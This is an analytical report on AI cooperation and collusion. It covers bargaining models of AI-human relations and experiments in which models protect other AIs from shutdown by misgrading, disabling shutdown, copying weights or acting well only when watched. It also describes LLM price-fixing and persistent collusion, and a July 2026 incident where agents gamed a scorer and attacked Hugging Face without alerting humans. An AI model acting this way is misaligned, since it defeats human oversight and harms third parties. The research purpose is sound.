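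He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. This is encouraging, but the outcomes he counts as better include slavery. He argues that a patient AI would give its slaves food, education and medical care if this made them more productive.

The model also assumes that human work is worth something to the AI. Suppose robots could mine the zinc so well that the AI got 70 a year after people left. That is more than the 60 it gets by holding back, so it should take everything, no matter how patient it is. Thompson answers that the AI might still leave the mining to people, as a lawyer leaves her tax return to an accountant. This argument fails once the land and energy people use are worth more to the AI than their work.

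Rivalry between AIs gives people somewhere to go, but it may also make an AI less patient. If the AI has a 60% chance each year of losing its region to a rival, a gain next year is worth at most 40% of the same gain today. With the numbers in the table, the AI would take everything now.

### How much would competing AIs pay?

If several AIs need human workers, they can try to outbid each other for them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) shows that this competition raises humans' share of resources, but only up to what people add to production, the same limit as in the coalition model. If an AI can produce 90% as much without people as with them, it will give them at most 10% of resources, however many rivals it has. Once AIs can produce just as much without people, humans gain nothing from this competition.

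People may not need a large share of resources to live well. In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, AI makes people's resources more productive. If AI makes them 20 times as productive, people need only 5% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. AIs that didn't care about people could still leave them that share if people's help added more than 5% to output.

An AI with enough bargaining power may give people even less. In a negotiation, each side can insist only on what it would get if the talks failed. If AIs could then take people's land and energy, people might accept a peaceful deal that left them worse off than before AI existed. Both sides would still prefer that deal to none.

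Competition among AIs raises the human share, but people lose some of it when they compete with one another to supply the AIs. If an AI can buy the same chips or labour from any of several countries, each country has to underbid the others until it gains almost nothing. Mohseni finds that only a supplier that nobody can undercut keeps any leverage, such as a group of countries that jointly control chip production. People outside the group would depend on its generosity.

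Competition may also favour AIs that leave fewer resources to people. Suppose aligned AIs leave 5% of their resources to people, while misaligned AIs leave nothing and use that 5% to grow. If monitors catch 10% of the misaligned AIs and take 40% of the resources of each one caught, misaligned AIs as a group lose 4% on average. This is less than the 5% that aligned AIs give up, so the misaligned AIs spread at the expense of the aligned ones. If the monitors caught 20%, the average loss would be 8%, and the misaligned AIs would die out.

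Monitoring is less reliable when the monitors come from the same population of AIs, because misaligned monitors might not report anyone. In Mohseni's model, even monitors that would otherwise catch 20% fail to stop the spread once more than 37.5% of the population is misaligned. This result also requires growth to depend on how many resources an AI keeps, so developers could change the outcome by deliberately copying the aligned AIs.

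### Would AIs respect human property?

People might not need to work if they owned enough. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi agrees with the host's description of a future in which AIs do nearly all the work, while people own land or companies and live on the income. AIs could easily take this property, so the arrangement would last only if they had a reason not to.

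In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs would need secure property themselves. If they took everything from humans, each AI would have to wonder whether it was next, and none would want to invest. He compares humans to the people of Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and Alaska couldn't stop them. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. Russia's economy collapsed between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and took crops from peasants.

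Whether this fear would deter the AIs depends on how much humans own. Suppose 100 AIs each own 0.5% of the world's wealth and humans own the other half. If the AIs take the human half and divide it equally, each doubles its wealth. To be deterred, an AI would have to see at least a 50% chance of later losing everything because of the precedent. If humans own only 1%, each AI has 0.99% and can gain just 0.01%, so a 1% chance of losing everything is enough to deter it. Humans might therefore be safer owning a small share of a very rich world than owning half of it.

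However, even a 1% chance may be an overestimate if AIs can see exactly who is at risk. Yudkowsky and Soares used the farmer and his hen to make this point in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, arguing that property rules could be strict and still cover only AIs. Slavery in the United States strongly supports this objection. It lasted for generations alongside secure property for white people, who knew that the law would not let anyone enslave them. Laws that protect the old are different because the young expect to grow old and need the same protection, whereas no AI expects to become human.

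Assadi considers this kind of rule and doubts that AIs would draw the line between themselves and humans. Most groups that could go to war never do, and the AIs might divide into alliances that include people. He thinks that giving AIs no rights would make that division much more likely, because all AIs would then share a grievance. He notes that slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people.

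His argument depends on AIs entering the economy gradually. An AI far ahead of everyone else wouldn't need anyone's trust, and AIs that could coordinate perfectly could take human property while guaranteeing each other's. He puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at only 5–10%. He also doubts that AIs will ever coordinate perfectly, because neural networks are hard to understand even for the AIs that run on them. He accepts that some groups have lost everything. His clearest example is Tasmania, where a powerful society suddenly met one that had far simpler technology and no authorities to negotiate with.

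Alaskans may be safe from other Americans partly because nothing clearly separates the two groups. Other Americans can move to Alaska and own businesses there. Human property would be safer if it were just as hard to separate from AI property. For example, if people and AIs held shares in the same companies, AIs that seized the companies would also be robbing other AIs, though they could avoid this by cancelling only the human shares.

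Salib and Goldstein's argument relies on AIs wanting to trade with people, whereas Assadi's could work even after human labour had become worthless. But someone would still have to enforce the law. Mohseni points out that once people have no leverage, enforcement comes either from another AI, whose attitude to humans then matters, or from a restraint built into the AIs themselves, which is a form of alignment.

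### Losing influence without a plot

People could also keep all their legal rights and still lose control. According to Mohseni's summary, Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. Automation removes this reason. The resulting loss of control is known as gradual disempowerment.

A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and to listen when they strike. If nearly all its revenue comes from companies run by AIs, it can ignore a strike more easily. If machines also replace soldiers and police, there are no longer people in those jobs who could refuse an order to break up a strike.

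AIs checking one another would give little protection here. The theorem AI might stop the music AI from seizing power, but no one seizes power in this scenario. Each company automates because its competitors do, as in Critch's production web, and each government encourages automation to avoid falling behind.

People could also lose essential resources lawfully, if AIs that want more land and energy offer more money for them. If a person's income grows by 3% a year while AIs push up the price of energy by 20% a year, then after ten years the person can buy only about a fifth as much energy. Someone who owns a power company would do much better, so the outcome depends heavily on who owns what when the change begins.

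Humans whose work AIs could take over are often compared to horses. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, although nobody was hostile to them. But people, unlike horses, can vote and own property. The comparison is strongest if people stop being useful long before they notice that their votes and property matter less.

A more hopeful reply is that AIs that don't need people may have no reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this for AIs that can get what they want without using anything people have. The argument is much less likely to hold for AIs with unlimited goals, which always have a use for more land and energy.

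### What people would need to keep

In a war between AIs, people would need food, water and power that didn't depend on either side's networks. An alliance with one AI could help, but people who became essential to it would also become a target for the other. They would be safer providing something that both sides wanted and neither could easily seize, such as a trusted record of who had broken a truce.

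People living under Thompson's rival AIs would need to be able to leave and take their skills or equipment with them, and at least one other AI would have to accept them. A treaty between AIs to return anyone who fled could be as dangerous to people as a treaty to attack them.

If people relied on trade, they would need to keep supplying something that AIs couldn't get elsewhere. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AIs use still depends on people, as well as what the AIs can do. Once AIs no longer need any of this, people's only leverage is the harm they can do to the AIs. In the earlier example, where people need 5% of resources, they would have to be able to make the AIs lose more than 5% of their output. A threat that was large enough one year could be too small the next, because the AIs' output would keep growing.

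Legal standing would help most if people secured it early, while they could still stop the development of more powerful AIs. But a rule that halted every AI above a certain level of ability could backfire. Mohseni shows that even an aligned AI might then hide its abilities so that it could continue its work. People would need other evidence of what an AI would do with its power, and monitors who had nothing to gain from protecting it.

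## Do today's AI models collude or protect one another in experiments?

An AI auditor might protect another AI even if it had nothing to gain. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies on office tasks in which honest work would get another model shut down. All eight sometimes acted to save the other model, although nobody had told them to.

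### Saving a colleague

In these tests, a model works for an imaginary company and judges another AI agent. In one task, it summarises a year of financial data and gives the agent a grade. The data show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require the lowest grade, which means shutdown. In another task, it marks twenty of the agent's answers, and an honest mark is too low for the company to keep the agent. In other tasks, it looks after files on a server that is about to close, and the agent's weights will be lost if the model follows its instructions.

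The model learns about the agent from a record of their past work together. The record includes a trust score, which is 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one.

Some models gave misleading grades. Others disabled the shutdown system, copied the weights elsewhere, or followed the rules only when they thought people were watching. The Claude models often refused the task openly and argued that the shutdown was unethical. Models protected good partners most, at rates of up to 99% in the study, though that figure was not typical. They also protected partners they recognised as uncooperative, but less often.

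Models also resisted their own shutdown more when they had an AI colleague. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on decisions about their own shutdown. GPT-4o resisted in 1% of trials when the prompt mentioned no other AI, and in 43% when it did. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. In Palisade's earlier test, by contrast, models resisted more after learning that no other copy of them existed. The two results are compatible because a colleague is different from a copy, but they show how much a small change in the prompt can matter.

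*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, repeats the main experiment with five of the eight models and at least 50 runs for each combination of model, task and partner. In most tasks, protection again increased with the trust score. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original rates, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The original researchers also got different results when they reran their own Gemini 3 Flash test unchanged, possibly because Google had changed the model. The direction of the effect therefore seems more reliable than any particular percentage.

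### Is it loyalty to other AIs?

The replication also tested whether models favour AIs in particular. Four models were told that the poor performer was a human employee who would be fired. They protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

This is evidence against solidarity among AIs. The models were lenient to both humans and AIs, whereas in Yudkowsky's argument AIs side with each other and leave humans out. But the leniency is a problem for Karnofsky's plan to have AIs catch each other's mistakes, because a lenient auditor may let mistakes pass even if it doesn't prefer AIs to people.

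Potter and colleagues don't claim to know why the models behave this way. Their possible explanations include role-play, patterns copied from training data, and safety training that taught models too broad an idea of harm (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). A real motive to preserve other AIs is also possible. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the researchers on "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Such an aversion would fit the result with human employees.

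Some critics think the models may have recognised a test and behaved accordingly. *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, a blog post, relays this objection from an Axios report, along with Potter's reply that the team never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect their peers. The setup supports the critics in one respect, because the imaginary company is called OpenBrain, also the name of the leading AI company in AI 2027, a story about an AI that deceives its developers. A model that recognised the name might have behaved like the AI in the story.

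Another possible cause is the wording of prompts. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind traced much of the earlier evidence of AIs resisting their own shutdown to prompts that stressed how important the AI's goal was. Without that language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, said her team's prompts contained no such language.

The replication makes simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation. It used an AI to classify the written reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the runs where the model misbehaved, that reasoning included an acknowledgment of a conflict with its instructions, followed by a justification for the choice. Thinking for longer made Gemini 3 Flash protect its partner more often, but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 do so less often.

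In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion weights, larger models generally protected other AIs less, though the decline was uneven. This is mildly reassuring about stronger AIs, because we might expect more capable models to protect other AIs more if doing so were a clever strategy. But larger models may also be better at noticing that they are being tested.

Further training doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour either. The replication tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its later training. The four kinds of misbehaviour had a combined rate of 16.3% at the first stage and 15.1% at the last. Copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%, so measuring only the copying would have overstated how much training reduced misbehaviour overall.

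These results don't show whether an AI favours its own copies, because the three conditions differ in the partners' work record, not in how closely their weights are related. The models also had nothing to gain from their partners, so we need other experiments to learn whether AIs cooperate when they can benefit from it.

### Copies that sell against each other

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that language models setting prices for rival sellers could keep prices above the competitive level. Nobody told the models to collude, and they couldn't send each other messages. Changing the prompt affected the prices, but they stayed above the competitive level.

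*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes such collusion harder. Most of the sellers were copies of one DeepSeek model. Each copy saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, but had no information about how demand worked. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, was $1.47. A single owner of both businesses would have charged $1.92.

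When the researchers told two copies to value future profits, the copies settled on a price of about $1.80 in all ten runs. Under the researchers' demand formula, each seller earned nearly 50% more profit at that price than it would have by competing. In their written reasoning, the copies often mentioned avoiding a price war.

This is direct evidence about copies with conflicting instructions, such as the assistants booking flights to Lisbon and Oslo from one travel budget. Each copy worked for its own seller, so they were two agents by the rule in *How to Count AIs*, but they still cooperated at the customers' expense. Giving copies opposing jobs may therefore not be enough to make them check each other.

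Giving them different time horizons helped more. When one cared about the future and the other didn't, the average price was $1.62. Two copies that cared only about immediate profit charged the competitive price. Both results fit the theory that collusion requires patience. Hiding the rival's past prices from one of two patient sellers lowered the average to $1.58, which supports Drexler's advice to limit what AIs can learn about each other.

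In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), sellers run by GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet colluded more when they could exchange messages. Oversight reduced the collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure could keep colluding even while a regulator watched.

### Does adding more AIs help?

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers from two to five. They compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but their demand formula implies a lower competitive price with more sellers, as the fourth column shows.

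| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | never settled | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

With five sellers, prices had not settled after 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues put the price, $1.51, just 3% above the competitive level, but it was about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers, even though it counts only the lowest price in the final round of each run. The five sellers coordinated badly but still didn't compete fully.

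Three sellers did better for themselves than two. They charged exactly $2.00, the price the formula gives for a single owner of all three businesses. They may have chosen it simply because it is a round number, which is easier for several sellers to agree on without talking than $1.87.

The number of AIs matters, but the experiment tested only two to five sellers, and adding a third seller made things worse before a fourth and fifth made them better. All the sellers were copies of one model, so the experiment can't show what the same number of more varied AIs would do.

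Mixing models of different sizes did little to prevent collusion. A patient copy of the DeepSeek model and a smaller model with 14 billion weights took more than twice as long to settle on a price as two copies of the larger one, but they still reached $1.78. The researchers had expected that differences between the sellers might disrupt collusion, but this difference made the larger model the leader, with a fairly steady price that the smaller one gradually learned to follow.

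Results from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini give further reason for doubt about diversity. In five runs, two patient sellers using this model charged an average of $2.31, more than a single owner would have charged. Customers paid far more than they would have under competition, but the sellers' profits were probably little better. The average price fell to $2.00 when one seller cared only about immediate profit, and to $2.09 when one couldn't see the other's past prices, but both were still well above the competitive price of $1.47.

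### Written rules and real penalties

A simple instruction not to collude worked very well on GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers given it charged $1.04 for units that cost them $1.00 to make, and earned only about a tenth of the profit they would have made under ordinary competition.

The same kind of instruction failed in a different market, a Cournot market, where companies choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of two companies that could each make two goods. In one version, each company could make a different good more cheaply, at a cost of 40 instead of 50. The companies divided the market without exchanging messages, and each came to dominate its cheaper good in all ten runs.

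*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used this market to compare three conditions. In the first, the models just tried to make a profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a separate program watched the market and could warn a company, then fine it and finally suspend it. A company could recover its good standing. The program never changed what a company decided to produce.

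The researchers ran each condition 90 times, with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored collusion from 0 to 4. Without rules, the average score was 3.1 and half the runs reached the most severe level. The written ban made no reliable difference. With enforced penalties, the average fell to 1.8 and only 5.6% of runs were severe.

The penalties are meant to make collusion unprofitable. If collusion earns a company an extra 10 in each round, and it has a one in four chance of being caught, a fine of at least 40 removes the expected gain. This can work even if the AI doesn't care about the rule, as long as it wants to avoid the fine.

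Half of the six pairings combined models from different companies. Without any rules, the average score across all pairings was 3.1 out of a maximum of 4. If every pairing had the same number of runs, the mixed pairs must have averaged at least 2.2. So models from different companies, which belong to our case of similar training, also divided the market.

But a divided market isn't always bad for customers. In the 2024 experiment, a company often made about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If each company did this with a different good, there would be 85 units of each, and the price under the game's rules would be 57.50. That is lower than the price under ordinary competition (63.33) or a monopoly (70), even though the market would look highly collusive. The scores in the 2026 experiment also measure how far companies divide the market, not how much customers pay.

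This may also explain why a written ban worked on prices but not on quantities. A seller can obey a ban on price collusion by cutting its price. In the Cournot market, a company that makes more of whatever it can make cheaply might not realise that it is dividing the market. The program fined companies when it detected signs of market division, so they could tell what to change. Fines might have done less against a form of collusion that the program wasn't designed to detect.

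Penalties have also worked on simpler pricing programs. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe a study in which a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average almost eliminated collusion. However, superintelligent AIs might disable the system that penalises them, which the AIs in these experiments couldn't do.

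### Can people stop collusion after it starts?

Developers may discover collusion only after it has gone on for some time. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied how to stop it in a game developed by Shi, Zhang and Yang, who had found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models.

In each round of the game, two AI agents check computer programs, then decide whether to accept each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete record. These records are at least 2,000 characters long, but a message can hold only 200, so an agent can never accept without breaking this rule. The agents earn points for judging correctly whether the other did its job properly, so accepting anyway usually earns them points. Cahyono counts a round as collusive if both agents accept.

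He saved 15 histories of collusion from each of three recent models, then continued each one in several ways. The table shows how often both agents kept breaking the rule.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Points stopped, and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Accepting cost 10 points, and an audit message said why | 19% | 82% | 86% |
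| Points stopped, and both agents lost their memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never earned points didn't collude at all, so the points started the collusion. But it often continued after the points stopped. One DeepSeek agent that had been told of the change wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

The effect of replacing one agent in each pair depended on whether the points continued. If the points had stopped, the new agent never accepted unverified work, but its partner still did so in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. If the points continued, the new agent soon learned to accept unverified work too. Collusion returned within five rounds in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were new.

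Collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs that brought in a different company's model, and in every combination of models it returned more often than it arose between two new agents. These results suggest that regularly replacing agents may not reliably break up collusion. An honest newcomer isn't much protection if all the agents around it are cheating successfully and it can earn more by doing the same.

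Deleting the agents' memory ended the collusion, as Drexler would expect, but usually only when all of it was deleted. Cahyono also tried deleting only the agents' messages, only their private notes, or only the reasons for past decisions. Each of these partial deletions was tested on three models, and only one of the nine tests ended the collusion.

The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When agents could send complete records, the colluding agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. To earn points, they had been breaking a rule they couldn't follow, and they stopped once they could check the work properly. This is very different from Yudkowsky's checker, which knowingly approves a dangerous design.

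The results also cover only pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds. Pairs that took longer might have stopped more easily, so the percentages in the table may be too high for AI agents in general.

### Models that refuse, report or fail to cooperate

Not every model helps other AIs. At least one of the four that Yang tested carried out its shutdown instructions in full. In Cahyono's experiment, when the newcomers had no points to earn, they refused to join a partner that was already breaking the rule. These are the closest the experiments come to showing an honest examiner spoiling a plot, although refusing to join is easier than reporting a partner.

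An AI could also have a direct reason to report others. Competition authorities often give immunity to the first company that confesses to a cartel and reveals the rest. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion this way, while the European Commission fined other members of the cartel a total of €2.93 billion. Idowu and colleagues suggest doing the same for AIs, with smaller rewards for later confessions. They also suggest adding agents whose job is to expose collusion.

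These are proposals, not experimental results. Idowu and colleagues also point out that people can copy or slightly alter an AI at almost no cost. A model with a bad reputation could return under a new name, and it might be unclear which version deserved the penalty or the immunity.

AIs sometimes fail to cooperate even when cooperating would benefit them. The five patient sellers, for example, couldn't settle on a price, although they were patient enough to keep prices high. Each valued a dollar in the next round at 95 cents, and even in the harsher model discussed earlier, five sellers need a value of only 80 cents. Their written reasoning was partly about the danger of being undercut and partly about the danger of starting a price war.

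This supports the view that groups of AIs can miss an opportunity to collude simply because coordination is hard. But the sellers had no way to discuss prices. Cahyono cites the Colosseum study, in which AI agents with a private channel formed coalitions that benefited at their team's expense. He also cites Aharon and colleagues, who found that when models couldn't communicate, those from the same family were more likely to make the same choice. This suggests that copies and closely related models need less communication to coordinate.

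The experiments offer much less evidence about AIs with unrelated goals. Rival AI sellers pursue profit for different companies, but they can all earn more if prices stay high. Nobody in these studies trained one AI to care about theorems and another to care about music, then gave them a chance to cooperate against people.

The closest comparison may be a test in which Keppo and colleagues paired their language model with a Q-learning program, a much simpler AI that learns by trial and error which price to charge after each combination of prices. Such programs can collude with each other, but in 20 runs the language model and the program never settled on a stable high price. The language model held its price steady to invite cooperation, but the program kept changing its own price regardless.

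That is the clearest case in these experiments of very different AIs failing to collude, but it may not apply to superintelligent AIs. The program failed to respond because it could only look up past prices in a table, whereas a superintelligent AI could probably work out what an unfamiliar rival was offering.

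## What happened when about 1,200 AI agents found one another in July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of computer security tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

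*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

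### A request for help

Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw named in the task gave no way to reach the flag. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software packages. It had found it could leave notes there, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

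The messages were so short and full of abbreviations that an outsider could hardly follow them, but other agents often understood them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, copies may need much less communication to cooperate than unrelated agents do.

Agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another on an earlier message board in May. In early July their activity crashed the store that held the notes, and OpenAI's rebuild of the store erased them. Agents had a new board running within days. In Cahyono's experiment, deleting all of the agents' memory ended their collusion, but here the erased notes may not have been the only memory. OpenAI points out that the internal research model behind most of the activity had been in training while the earlier board existed. Any habit it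 learned then would have stayed in its weights.

Keeping agents apart may become even harder. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### An organisation nobody designed

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any of these agents could have passed by handing in the flag. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check they expected.

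The mistake gave them a shared objective. A way to fool the scorer would help every agent with an impossible task.

About ten hours after the first request for help, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became a coordinator, though nobody at OpenAI had put it in charge. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

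The agents also developed rules that let an agent claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to use it, because only the owner was supposed to change that file. The teammate looked up what the team had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent.

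### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments could make the agent that ran them fail its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. Recruiters also approached agents that had already seen their calculated flag, because those agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

One volunteer announced an experiment that might crash its system and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, the others were warning against repeating it. A second agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The second agent seems to have given in, although Wijk and colleagues aren't sure it went through with the experiment. A third had a very large budget left and worried about giving up its own chance,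 but finally reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

An agent may need very little concern for others to make such a sacrifice. Suppose it thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that giving up that chance would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, it would lose 0.02 passes and the others would gain a total of 3. It should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at even 1% of its own. An agent with a 90% chance of passing would have to value another's pass at 30% of its own to do the same.

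The numbers are invented, but one agent's behaviour fits the pattern. It had proposed a type of experiment that several others then tried at their own risk. When its turn came, it thought it already had a good chance of passing, and it cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting it.

Agents mostly helped one another without asking for anything in return. A few explicitly traded favours, but this was a very small part of the activity on the board, and the investigators didn't notice agents free-riding on others' work. The theory that players in repeated dealings cooperate because the others would punish cheating therefore explains little of this cooperation.

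### Why they joined the attack

On 10 July, an agent found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face accounts online and shared them on the board. The next day, agents broke into the company's systems, and hundreds stopped their other work to join in. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

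This doesn't mean 90% of AI agents would join such an attack. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. The 533 came from the small minority that had found the board and stayed on it, many of them because they were already looking for a way to cheat.

The investigators had an AI sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
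|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the software in its own task | 25 |
| To help peers, strengthen the group or return a favour | 21 |

Nobody had time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined hoping to learn something that would help them pass, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. Elsewhere in the records, though, agents often said they wanted to help their peers, and many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own task.

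Their peers' behaviour also gave agents an excuse to continue. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions, but one of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Other agents treated a peer's message as permission. In an example from OpenAI, an agent stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

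### Refusals, a veto and no reports

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI adds that some agents "walked away" from the group and some acted to stop a transfer of private data, but doesn't give numbers.

The most effective objection stopped an email. An agent wanted to write politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the group to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected does not seem to have opposed the attack itself, since its name matches that of the agent that found the exposed credentials.

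One objection stopped the email because the sender had asked for a veto and respected it. The attack didn't need everyone's consent, so when an agent refused to join, the others continued without it. This fits Drexler's point that collusion is easier when a plot can survive some defectors.

No agent alerted a human. The investigators searched all their records and found between three and six agents that had considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and others saw no way to report anything. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after it saw a private key.

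If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting somebody, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million. So either each agent's chance was much lower than 1%, or the agents weren't deciding independently. As in the informer model, 1,200 copies that decide alike may in effect make only one decision.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes AIs will inform on one another, but it wasn't a fair test. No one had promised the agents a reward for informing, and those that considered it saw no obvious person to tell. The agents also showed little fear of informers. They posted their plans where any agent on the board could read them, and they rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

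People might not have acted on a report either. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using the software store as a message board during an earlier ExploitGym test. OpenAI says the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

### Disputes and signatures

As more agents worked on the same systems, they interfered with each other. One agent found that somebody had overwritten its work even though it had asked everyone to hold off, and suspected a careless or hostile agent. Another complained that a peer's constant updates were blocking a shared queue and that the peer had ignored requests to pause.

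The board also gave agents no way to prove who had written a message. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages digitally. An agent that signs messages keeps one key secret and publishes a matching key, which others can use to check that the holder of the secret key wrote the message. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

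This is a real example of AIs building a tool for trusting one another. A signature shows that two messages come from the same sender, but not that the sender is honest, which the theorem AI and the music AI would need to know before agreeing to a truce.

The signatures also can't explain the earlier cooperation, because the attack had peaked two days before. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs. They included the main coordinators of the attack, which then wound down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

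### Copies with separate tasks

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The incident therefore provides evidence almost entirely about the first of the three cases, copies of one model, and a little about different models from similar training.

Each copy had its own task and budget, and the agent with the large budget clearly distinguished its own chance of passing from the team's success. This is a reason to treat them as separate agents under the rule in *How to Count AIs*, but having separate goals wasn't enough to make them check one another.

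But the agents had little to fight over. One agent's pass didn't make another fail, whereas two AIs that want the same computer, one to prove theorems and the other to compose music, can't both use it at once. If OpenAI had told the agents that only ten of them could pass, they might have hidden their discoveries or sabotaged their rivals. Also, none of the agents was assigned to protect Hugging Face or catch cheats. The incident is therefore very weak evidence about how AIs with opposed goals would behave.

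Training may also have encouraged the cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and share information through an official tool. In old training records, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised their own channels, and training had reinforced this behavior. During one training run, serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training in teamwork.

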